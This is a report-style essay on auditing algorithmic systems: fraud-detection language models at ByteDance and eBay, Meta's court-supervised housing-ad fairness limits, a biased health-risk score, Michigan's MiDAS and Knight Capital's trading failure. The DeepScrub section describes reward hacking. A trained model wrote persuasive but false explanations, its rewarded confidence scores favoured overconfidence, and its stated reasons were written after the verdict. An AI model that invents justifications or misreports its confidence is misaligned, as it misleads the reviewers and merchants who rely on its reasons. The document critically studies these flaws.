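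The live pilot is better evidence. For four weeks, DeepScrub and the usual first-stage reviewers both judged about 10,000 orders that simple rules had flagged, and senior experts decided who was right. DeepScrub had 91.8% precision and 88.5% recall, compared with 75.2% and 49.7% for the reviewers. Because the experts ruled on flagged orders regardless of the model's decision, selective labels did not distort the comparison among these orders. The recall figures exclude fake orders that the rules failed to flag. ByteDance now uses DeepScrub for first-stage review and says it has cut manual work at that stage by 94%.

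### Readable, accurate or faithful

A written reason is readable if a person can follow it, accurate if it matches the order, and faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. A merchant appealing a penalty needs all three, but the rewards mostly encourage readability.

Lin and colleagues had another language model check every statement in the explanations against the order. The 4B and 8B models passed more than 80% of the time, both before and after training. The 14B model's pass rate fell by 46.7 percentage points, although its verdicts improved. In one case it treated an email address as suspicious because the address had supposedly never been used, although the record showed it was first seen 1,960 days earlier. The researchers call this reward hacking and suggest that the larger model learned to be persuasive. But their reward depended only on a correct verdict and the required format.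 It did not measure persuasiveness or penalize false reasons, which is enough to explain why training did not prevent the decline.

This check tests accuracy, which the researchers call "factual faithfulness". They could have tested faithfulness in the stricter sense by changing a fact that an explanation relied on and seeing whether the verdict changed. It might not always have changed, because their 8B model learned to state its verdict first and justify it afterwards, so the written reasons can't have been the steps by which it reached the verdict. That model also had the highest F1, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that accurate detection needs written intermediate reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes the same behaviour in models rewarded for answers and format on other tasks, and adds penalties for revealing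 the answer too early.

You et al. do reward the reasoning. Part of the reward depends on how much the written reasons raise the model's probability of giving the correct answer. This is a step towards faithfulness, since reasons that make no difference to the answer add nothing to this part of the reward. But a sentence that just states the conclusion would also raise that probability. To discourage this, the team multiplies the result by the share of expected keywords that appear in the reasons, though a model can raise that share by learning the keywords. Many of the example explanations used in training came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that had been given the correct label and wrote reasons to fit it.

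DeepScrub also states how confident it is, and the formula for that has a flaw that anyone can check:

accuracy reward = 0.9 × (correct? 1 or 0) × confidence + 0.1 × similarity to the model explanation

Confidence counts as 1 for "high", 2/3 for "medium" and 1/3 for "low". With a similarity of 0.8, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.98 if the model reports high confidence and 0.38 if it reports low confidence. A wrong answer gets 0.08 either way. Reporting high confidence therefore never reduces the reward, so the model has no incentive to report lower confidence when it is unsure. A penalty for confident mistakes would fix this.

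A second feature of the training could have a similar side effect. The model answers once, gets suggestions, and answers again. The suggestions may come from another model that has seen the correct answer. The team combines the advantages of the two answers, A₁ and A₂, as

A = 0.7 × A₂ + 0.3 × (A₂ − A₁) = A₂ − 0.3 × A₁

If the second answer has an advantage of 1, the total is 0.7 after a good first answer (A₁ = 1) and 1.3 after a bad one (A₁ = −1). This difference is meant to reward improvement, but it could also reward a bad first answer. In live use, the model answers only once. Removing the two-round procedure lowered the average F1 from 0.853 to 0.837, so the procedure seems to have helped overall.

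### How eBay treats declined payments

*LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at eBay in which a language model writes the code for a reward but is never shown a payment. A small neural network learns from that reward when to block a payment, either before or after the card issuer's check. eBay tests the result and reports back to the language model, which then writes a better reward. Even with a reward that people wrote, the network achieved 69.7% precision at 80% recall, measured by value, compared with 66.6% for eBay's existing gradient-boosting score. Part of that gain may come from using information from both before and after the issuer's check, since the existing score used only information from before it.

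The 2025 system learned only from payments that eBay had approved, because a blocked payment can never lead to a chargeback, the reversal that reveals fraud. Banks similarly can't observe whether loan applicants they turned down would have repaid, and they call methods for inferring these missing outcomes reject inference. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the blocked payments to the training data. In February 2026, the sample contained 3.91 million blocked payments and 2.06 million approved ones.

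For approved payments, the reward uses the known outcome. It adds 2 for stopping a fraud, subtracts 3 for blocking an honest buyer and subtracts 2 for missing a fraud, all multiplied by a weight that depends on the payment's value. For blocked payments, the researchers offered the language model 14 signals, including the older scores that had led to the block. They expected it to compare old and new scores, but the code it wrote compares the main score from eBay's newest gradient-boosting model with a threshold for the buyer's type. It rewards blocking if the score is above the threshold and passing if it is below.

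For an established buyer, the threshold is 0.70. If a payment scores 0.60, letting it through earns 0.10 × 1.8 = 0.18 before the issuer's check and could earn another 0.10 afterwards, for a maximum of 0.28. But the code adds a flat bonus of 0.5 for any early block of a previously blocked payment, so blocking such a payment earns more than letting it through, even though its score is below the threshold. The code also limits every reward to between −2 and 2. For an approved payment with a weight of 1 or more, this reduces the penalty for blocking an honest buyer from 3 points to 2, the same as for missing a fraud.

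Qu and colleagues stress that people can audit the reward because it is code, and these two examples support this claim. The language model's code comments describe the reward as favouring precision, which the arithmetic only partly confirms. An auditor has to check numbers like these rather than rely on the comments, just as an analyst can't rely on a fraud model's written reasons.

The table compares results on payments from April to July 2026. Each figure is the share of blocked value that was really fraudulent.

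| Share of fraud caught, by value | Older production score | Network trained on approved payments | Network trained on approved and blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both networks use the newest scores while the production score is older. Adding the blocked payments helped in all three rows. At 80% the advantage held in every month, but at 90% the network without blocked payments did better in three months out of four.

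The new reward replaces the missing outcomes with the newest model's estimates, and such models have generally learned from approved payments too. If that model overestimates the risk of guests who check out without an account, the network learns to do the same. Qu and colleagues warn that earlier biases can carry over in this way and that nobody should treat these rewards as true labels. The test can't detect the problem because it also needs chargebacks, which exist only for payments the old system approved. eBay could get real evidence by approving a small random sample of payments it would otherwise block, much as the tax authority audits people at random, though this would let some fraud through.

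### Fraudsters who adapt

Fraudsters try to defeat the systems that track them, which drivers and viewers rarely do. Lin and colleagues tried a prompt in which experts listed warning signs, such as orders under $20 that thieves use to test stolen cards. A thief who learns of that rule can place a $21 order instead. The fraud in the next round of training data will then be the kind the model misses, and the old warning sign will look less useful than it is.

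Fraudsters have more time to act when fraud is confirmed late. eBay waited until September for reliable labels on payments up to the end of July, so a model trained on settled cases is at least a month out of date. The production score's precision at 80% recall fell from 61.3% in April to 19.3% in May. The researchers attribute such swings to a changing mix of fraud, which may include deliberate adaptation. All these studies test on later orders, which shows how well a model performs under ordinary change but not how criminals will respond once it starts blocking them.

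Publishing details of a fraud detection system is also riskier when fraudsters adapt. Amsterdam could publish Smart Check's features at fairly little risk, since few applicants were trying to deceive it. eBay published its reward code but concealed the names of its risk scores and the fraud rates for each type of buyer. Language models may add another weakness, because they read names, addresses and product descriptions that the fraudster typed.

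Some alignment techniques, such as preference pairs, have no obvious use against this kind of problem. A rater can say which of two chat answers is more helpful, but she can't say which of two verdicts on a payment is right unless she knows whether the payment was fraudulent, in which case a plain label is enough. Without that knowledge, her preference passes on the same suspicions that made the old records unreliable.

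Smart Check could not take a written constitution as input, so Amsterdam had to turn "share the burden equally" into a formula and a set of weights before it could affect the model. A language model can take written rules as input, and Lin and colleagues' list of warning signs is close to a constitution for fraud. With that list in the prompt, F1 after training reached only 0.18 to 0.19, about half of what the models achieved when they were free to look for their own signs. The prompt also required very short answers, so the rules may not have caused the low scores.

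Sparse autoencoders would have added nothing to Smart Check, because each input's contribution to the score was already visible. They might be more useful for a language model that screens payments for fraud. If the model's explanation cited an unfamiliar device, a researcher could check whether the feature for unfamiliar devices was active and whether reducing its activation changed the result.

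## Meta's housing ads: a court-supervised limit on a delivery algorithm

Meta records every time it shows someone an advert, so it can measure bias in who sees adverts without the problem of missing outcomes that Amsterdam's welfare office had. For almost three and a half years, a settlement with the US government required Meta to measure this bias for housing adverts, keep it within agreed limits and let an outside firm check the figures. The bias arises after the advertiser has chosen who may see the advert, when Meta's delivery system selects which of those people do.

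### How an advert for everyone reaches some people more than others

Whenever Facebook has space for an advert in someone's feed, it holds an auction among the advertisers trying to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the winning score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

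The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord bids 10 per click, her advert has a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival advert has a total value of 0.20. The system predicts a 1.6% chance of a click from one user and 1.4% from another:

first user: 10 × 0.016 + 0.05 = 0.21

second user: 10 × 0.014 + 0.05 = 0.19

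The landlord wins the first auction and loses the second, so a small difference between two predictions decides who sees her advert. If the predictions are slightly lower for one group on average, that group may see the advert far less often, even though she excluded nobody.

Prices can have a similar effect. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. This fits an earlier suggestion that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions.

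### The 2019 audit

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their adverts, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then inferred race from the regions in Facebook's reports. They ran each housing advert twice, swapping the regions the second time, so local differences in demand would not be mistaken for racial ones.

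The adverts offered homes to rent or buy, from fixer-uppers to luxury properties. They ran at the same time, with the same bidding strategy and the same target audience, which was half Black and half white. The audience Facebook reached ranged from 51% Black for some adverts to over 72% for others. All the adverts faced the same competition, so the difference must have come from how the system treated their content.

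Ali and colleagues also showed that this treatment didn't depend on users' reactions. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the adverts were aimed at all US adults, those with hidden male pictures still reached an audience of about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with hidden female pictures. Facebook's software had evidently classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

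The audit covered only the team's own adverts, so it doesn't show how skewed a typical housing advert was. A generic advert unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, so the housing adverts with the most even audiences were the ones whose content had changed delivery the most.

### The settlement and its measure

The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in 2018. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to stop using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's customers, and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

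The system compares an advert's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert on Meta's apps in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who sees the advert in question. The settlement weights each person in the eligible audience by the number of adverts they saw. If 100 men saw 300 adverts each and 100 women saw 200 each, men make up 60% of the weighted eligible audience.

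"Variance" here is not the statistician's variance. It is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the advert's impressions (the times Meta displayed it):

variance = ½ × sum of |eligible share − delivered share|

An invented advert might have these figures:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 |
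| Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| White | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The gaps add up to 28 percentage points, and the variance is half that, 14%. To match the baseline, 14% of the impressions would have to go to people in a different group. Moving 5% of the impressions from Black to white users would reduce the variance to 9%, within the settlement's looser limit of 10%.

Users state their sex, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and postcode with census statistics, and assigns the person to the most likely group if that group's probability is at least 50%. Meta adds random noise to the group totals to prevent anyone from working out the estimate for a particular person.

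Errors in these estimates can hide bias. Suppose two groups each make up half the baseline, but one gets 70% of the impressions, a variance of 20%. If the method misclassifies a fifth of each group as the other, the first group appears to get 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, and the measured variance is only 12%. Imana and colleagues warn that auditors who ignore such errors may underestimate disparities.

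### Adjusting bids while the advert runs

Meta trained the controller with reinforcement learning, as it later did with its ad writer, but rewarded it based on who saw an advert instead of on clicks. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. After each batch of impressions, the system updates its noisy count of who has seen the advert. In training, the controller gains a point for each new impression in a group that has had less than its share and loses a point for each one in a group that has had more.

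The controller multiplies the advertiser's bid. If the second user belongs to an underserved group, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the total value of showing her the landlord's ad from 0.19 to 10 × 0.014 × 1.2 + 0.05 = 0.218, enough to beat the rival's 0.20. For the first user, a multiplier of 0.9 lowers the total value from 0.21 to 0.194, and the landlord loses. One controller handles sex and another handles race, and the system raises the bid only if both controllers would raise it.

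Each of the two controllers receives an embedding learned from the user's past behaviour and a record of which groups are over or under their share, but not the user's sex or race. A controller can steer adverts towards women only if the embedding helps predict who is a woman, so it still depends on proxies for the labels it isn't given.

In a two-week live test, the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The reductions were larger in Meta's simulation, at 92% and 68%, which is a good reason to test such a system in real auctions.

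### Eight targets and an outside reviewer

The parties agreed on targets in January 2023, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set them out in a letter to the court. Each target is the share of housing adverts that must stay within a limit. The table covers adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. Its last column gives the results from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

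| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Four slightly lower targets applied to all housing adverts with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. This was Guidehouse's fifth report, and it had also verified compliance in earlier ones. The targets limit how many adverts may exceed a threshold, but not by how much, so an advert with a variance of 40% counts the same as one with 11%.

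Guidehouse recalculated every figure, and its results matched Meta's. This shows Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but Guidehouse worked from totals for each advert that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested the calculation on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to the privacy noise and to the 50% threshold for estimating race. It found that Meta left out some impressions, for example when it didn't know a user's postcode area. Guidehouse judged that none of this changed its conclusion, because Meta had beaten the targets by more than the largest error Guidehouse calculated from the gaps in the real data.

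Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer ran no test adverts and could not inspect Meta's systems, so it could do little to check whether the totals were true. But the settlement let the reviewer request anything it considered necessary and let the court settle disputes over access, so this weakness came partly from how the parties used the agreement.

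### An audit from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran two copies of each advert for 24 hours, spending $20 on each copy, and labelled one copy as housing to switch the system on. They advertised things like a hair product, golf and university courses instead of housing, because Meta may reject housing adverts that lack the label.

In each of the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The effect on variance by sex was harder to see because 15 of 18 adverts were already below 5% without correction. The team could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected adverts, which makes those adverts look closer to the baseline than they may have been. However, the estimate nearly matched the make-up of the accounts Meta found for the team's voter lists,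 so the main result is probably sound.

They also identified two gaps in the settlement's terms. Variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has an even split by sex. Large and small adverts also count equally, so Meta could in theory meet the target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of adverts. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions.

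There is no evidence that Meta exploited either gap. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against the idea that it exploited the one on size, because adverts with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group did. The figures don't show how often adverts with a million impressions met them.

### Equality by showing fewer people the advert

Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) criticises the targets because Meta could meet them by "leveling down". Suppose an advert would reach 600 women and 400 men from an evenly split eligible audience. Reaching 500 of each would bring the variance to zero, but so would cutting the number of women to 400 without reaching any more men.

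Imana and colleagues found signs of this. Across their 36 pairs, the system reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. When they looked more closely at the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert in four of six comparisons. The size of the loss may differ for housing, because the team chose adverts they expected to be heavily skewed. Finding a balanced audience probably costs more for a hair product aimed at Black women than for a two-bedroom flat.

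Housing law forbids discrimination and doesn't promise advertisers the cheapest audience. That is a fair defence of a 10% loss of reach when the group that had been missing out sees more of the advert, but not when both groups see less of it.

A better reply is that the loss is avoidable. Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. But splitting the budget means sorting people by race before the advert runs, which Meta designed its system to avoid, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. A simpler fix, which the team also suggests, is to bar the correction from reducing an advert's total impressions. Meta could also bear some of the cost.

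### Compared with evaluations of general models

Developers usually evaluate a chat model before release, on testers' questions, and often decide for themselves what result is good enough. Meta had to meet targets agreed with the government, its opponent in the lawsuit, and was measured on real adverts as people saw them. If it missed the targets for two periods in a row, the government could start a dispute process that might end with a court order. Because measurement was continuous, a bias that reversed after launch, as Smart Check's did in Amsterdam, would have appeared in the next four-monthly report.

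Making the targets legally binding seems to have mattered. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it had no binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair advert as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without any correction. The gap is large, but the test covered only one advert shown to three audiences.

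Such a limit needs a countable outcome and a baseline to compare it with. For an advert, the baseline is the eligible audience, but there is no similar baseline for whether a chat answer is honest or wise. Some harms from general models could still be measured this way. For example, a developer could commit to keeping its accuracy on welfare benefits questions in Spanish within two percentage points of its accuracy in English, and let an outsider grade a random sample of real conversations each month.

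A good result would still be evidence only about the variance, especially in Meta's system, where the controller works to improve the same number that the reviewer checks. The lawsuit also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and family status, which the targets don't cover. An advert could meet every target even if the system never showed it to parents with young children. The measure also doesn't account for the advertiser's own targeting. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white area, the eligible audience is mostly white too, and an advert that reaches almost no Black users can have a variance of zero.

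### After June 2026

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it ended on 27 June 2026. No extension or replacement appears to have been announced, so the limit has probably lapsed as a legal duty, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. The published results cover only January 2023 to August 2024, just under half the time the targets applied. They come from five reviewer's reports listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, which was last updated in January 2025. Outside researchers can still run paired ads for about $40 a pair, but if the two copies now reach similar audiences, they won't be able to tell whether Meta has switched the correction off or fixed the underlying predictions.

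## Three older failures: a health-risk score, an unemployment-fraud system and a trading program

Meta's settlement required it to keep comparing who saw its housing adverts with who could have seen them. Three older systems caused harm while the people in charge made no such comparison. One chose US patients for extra care, another accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud, and the third traded shares. Only the health score learned from data. The other two followed rules that people had written, so they are better evidence about how institutions supervise automated decisions than about what an optimiser learns.

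### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone the software scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

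The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict what her care would cost the next. Cost was the label, the outcome the model learned to predict, and was used as a proxy for how much care she needed. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination.

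Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000, so a perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score. If the programme admits everyone above $7,000, white patients need four illnesses to get in and Black patients need five. Predicting cost more accurately doesn't help, because the difference in cost is real.

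In the hospital's data, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Their later costs, however, were close to the predictions. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A company that tested its predictions only against the label would have concluded the score was fair. The researchers found the bias because they had the label, the scores and the medical records together, which outside auditors rarely do.

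### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in each model's top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
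| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice among these labels nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, though a designer could defend any of the labels as a sign of who would benefit from the programme.

In the study's best-known result, the share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so 26.7% is probably the better guide to what relabelling can achieve.

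The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included the kind of illness count used in the test. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so counting them may still understate illness among people with poor access to care.

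Doctors were supposed to add judgment to the score, but they corrected little of its bias against Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been enrolled at random at the same rates within each score band, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness in each band had been chosen.

Later researchers have looked for ways to catch a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method that compares candidate labels on a small sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. The method can help only if someone has recorded the alternative labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same health scores to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased.

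### Auditing a reward in the same way

The reward in a chat model's training plays the same role as cost in the hospital's health-risk score. A developer who checks that a reward model predicts raters' choices is repeating the test that the health score passed. That test can show that the model learned its label, but not whether the label was a good one.

A developer can easily adapt the researchers' test by collecting answers with nearly the same reward and comparing them on a quality that the reward doesn't measure directly. Suppose experts check 100 confident answers and 100 cautious ones, all with rewards between 2.0 and 2.1, and find factual errors in 18 of the confident answers and 9 of the cautious ones. The confident answers are then getting extra reward that offsets their additional errors. The developer would have missed this by checking only how often the reward model agreed with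 raters.

Companies that train language models for narrow jobs have done such checks unevenly. In 2025, Meta's team reported no test of whether AdLlama's adverts were true. In 2026, Lin and colleagues checked their fraud models' written reasons against the order records, but the reward did not depend on whether those reasons were accurate.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder in one respect than it was in the health case. It searches for outputs with high rewards, so a small gap between the reward and the aim can widen as training goes on. The health score only made predictions, and its training didn't search for patients who looked expensive without being ill. A developer using reinforcement learning therefore needs to repeat the audit during training and check the results against a second measure as reliable as a blood test, which doesn't exist for many qualities of a chat answer.

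### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency developed the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, when it was short of money. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it was not collecting fraud penalties (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). MiDAS cost $47 million and began operating in October 2013. According to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

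In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, written by the agency. It looked for mismatches between what employers reported and what claimants had said. One rule spread a claimant's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

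Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. The rule assigns her $500 for every week, so all eight reports look false.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to reply. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally provided false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The possible answers included "I needed the money". If she didn't reply, the rules treated her as having committed fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she had denied intent on the same form. Fraud requires intent, which no step in the program could establish.

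Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to check their accounts. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the case, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

### What the reviews found

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined old cases. The results depend heavily on which cases are counted:

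| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud finding overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, as of May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final review, August 2017: all unappealed cases in which the computer played some part | 62,784 | Nearly 70% |

The first error rate comes from a state review reported by the Associated Press (2017). The second row comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

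Many accounts wrongly apply the 93% to the whole system. The usual figure of 40,000 falsely accused people matches the number of residents whose cases the agency was still reviewing when it announced a settlement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), but some of those findings were upheld. The scale is still about right, since nearly 70% of 62,784 cases is roughly 44,000, and some people had more than one case.

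### Reviewers who followed the same rules

In the first two rows of the table, the error rate is about half as high for the cases that staff handled. Their involvement may explain the difference, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so those cases could have been different to begin with. The reviewers were still wrong almost half the time.

According to the court record, staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that a failure to respond meant fraud. In 72% of the staff-handled cases that were later reversed, the agency had relied on averaged wages. An employee who works from the same misleading number and has to follow the same rule as the computer isn't an independent check on it.

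The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review each one. This would have been safer than what the agency built, but an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval, making it less work to accept an accusation than to reject it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud.

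Appeals corrected errors slowly, if at all. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records that he protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible, and it later returned the money. Gilman argues that by 2014 the judges who heard such appeals had seen enough bad cases to alert the agency. The agency stopped only after pressure from the federal government, a class action and press coverage.

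### Who paid

Courts took years to settle who was responsible. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, let claimants sue agency officials for taking their property without a fair hearing. The opinion states that no human took part in the fraud findings, but at that stage the judges had to accept the complaint's version of the facts. Later evidence showed that staff had handled parts of some plaintiffs' cases. When the same court decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), only four plaintiffs remained, and none of them had lost benefits immediately. Two supervisors won because the procedures in those cases had not violated clearly established law. Two contractors settled for $120,000 and $60,000.

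Claimants had more success suing the state. In Bauserman's case, Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. A $20 million settlement followed in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr notes that claimants had waited nearly nine years, during which some had lost homes or gone bankrupt. A 2017 state law requires a person to take part in fraud findings. Michigan's experience with staff-handled cases suggests that this rule is too weak, because it doesn't specify what that person must be able to see or change.

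### Time and power to overturn a decision

Frontier developers also rely on reviewers, who read flagged conversations, approve an agent's riskier actions and judge whether test results allow a release. Reviewers may often agree with the system because it is good or because disagreeing is too much trouble. To find out which, a developer can add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also measure how many steps it takes to reject a recommendation and how long reviewers have for each case.

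ByteDance had senior experts check its fake-order model in the 2026 pilot, but cut most of the manual work at the first stage of review. The model's accuracy may justify the cut, but it leaves fewer people to notice when fraud changes. Gilman sees a cruder version of Michigan's mistake in the US Department of Government Efficiency, which she describes as firing workers and replacing them with AI to detect fraud.

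MiDAS is a poor example of how learned systems fail, because an engineer could have found the wage-spreading rule by reading the code and fixed it in an afternoon. Nobody can read a language model's rules this way, so reviewers have to judge its outputs, and an expert may need hours to check a long piece of work by an agent. Developers who can't check everything properly would do better to check a random sample thoroughly than to have someone glance at every case.

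### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

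SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Engineers reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function they intended to delete. They installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

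The exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of those positions.

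### Why nobody stopped it

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

At the 9:30 opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

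One simple automatic rule would have caught the fault:

shares traded for an order ≤ shares the customer asked for

Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups but had not added one to SMARS.

The technology team therefore looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This brought back Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it.

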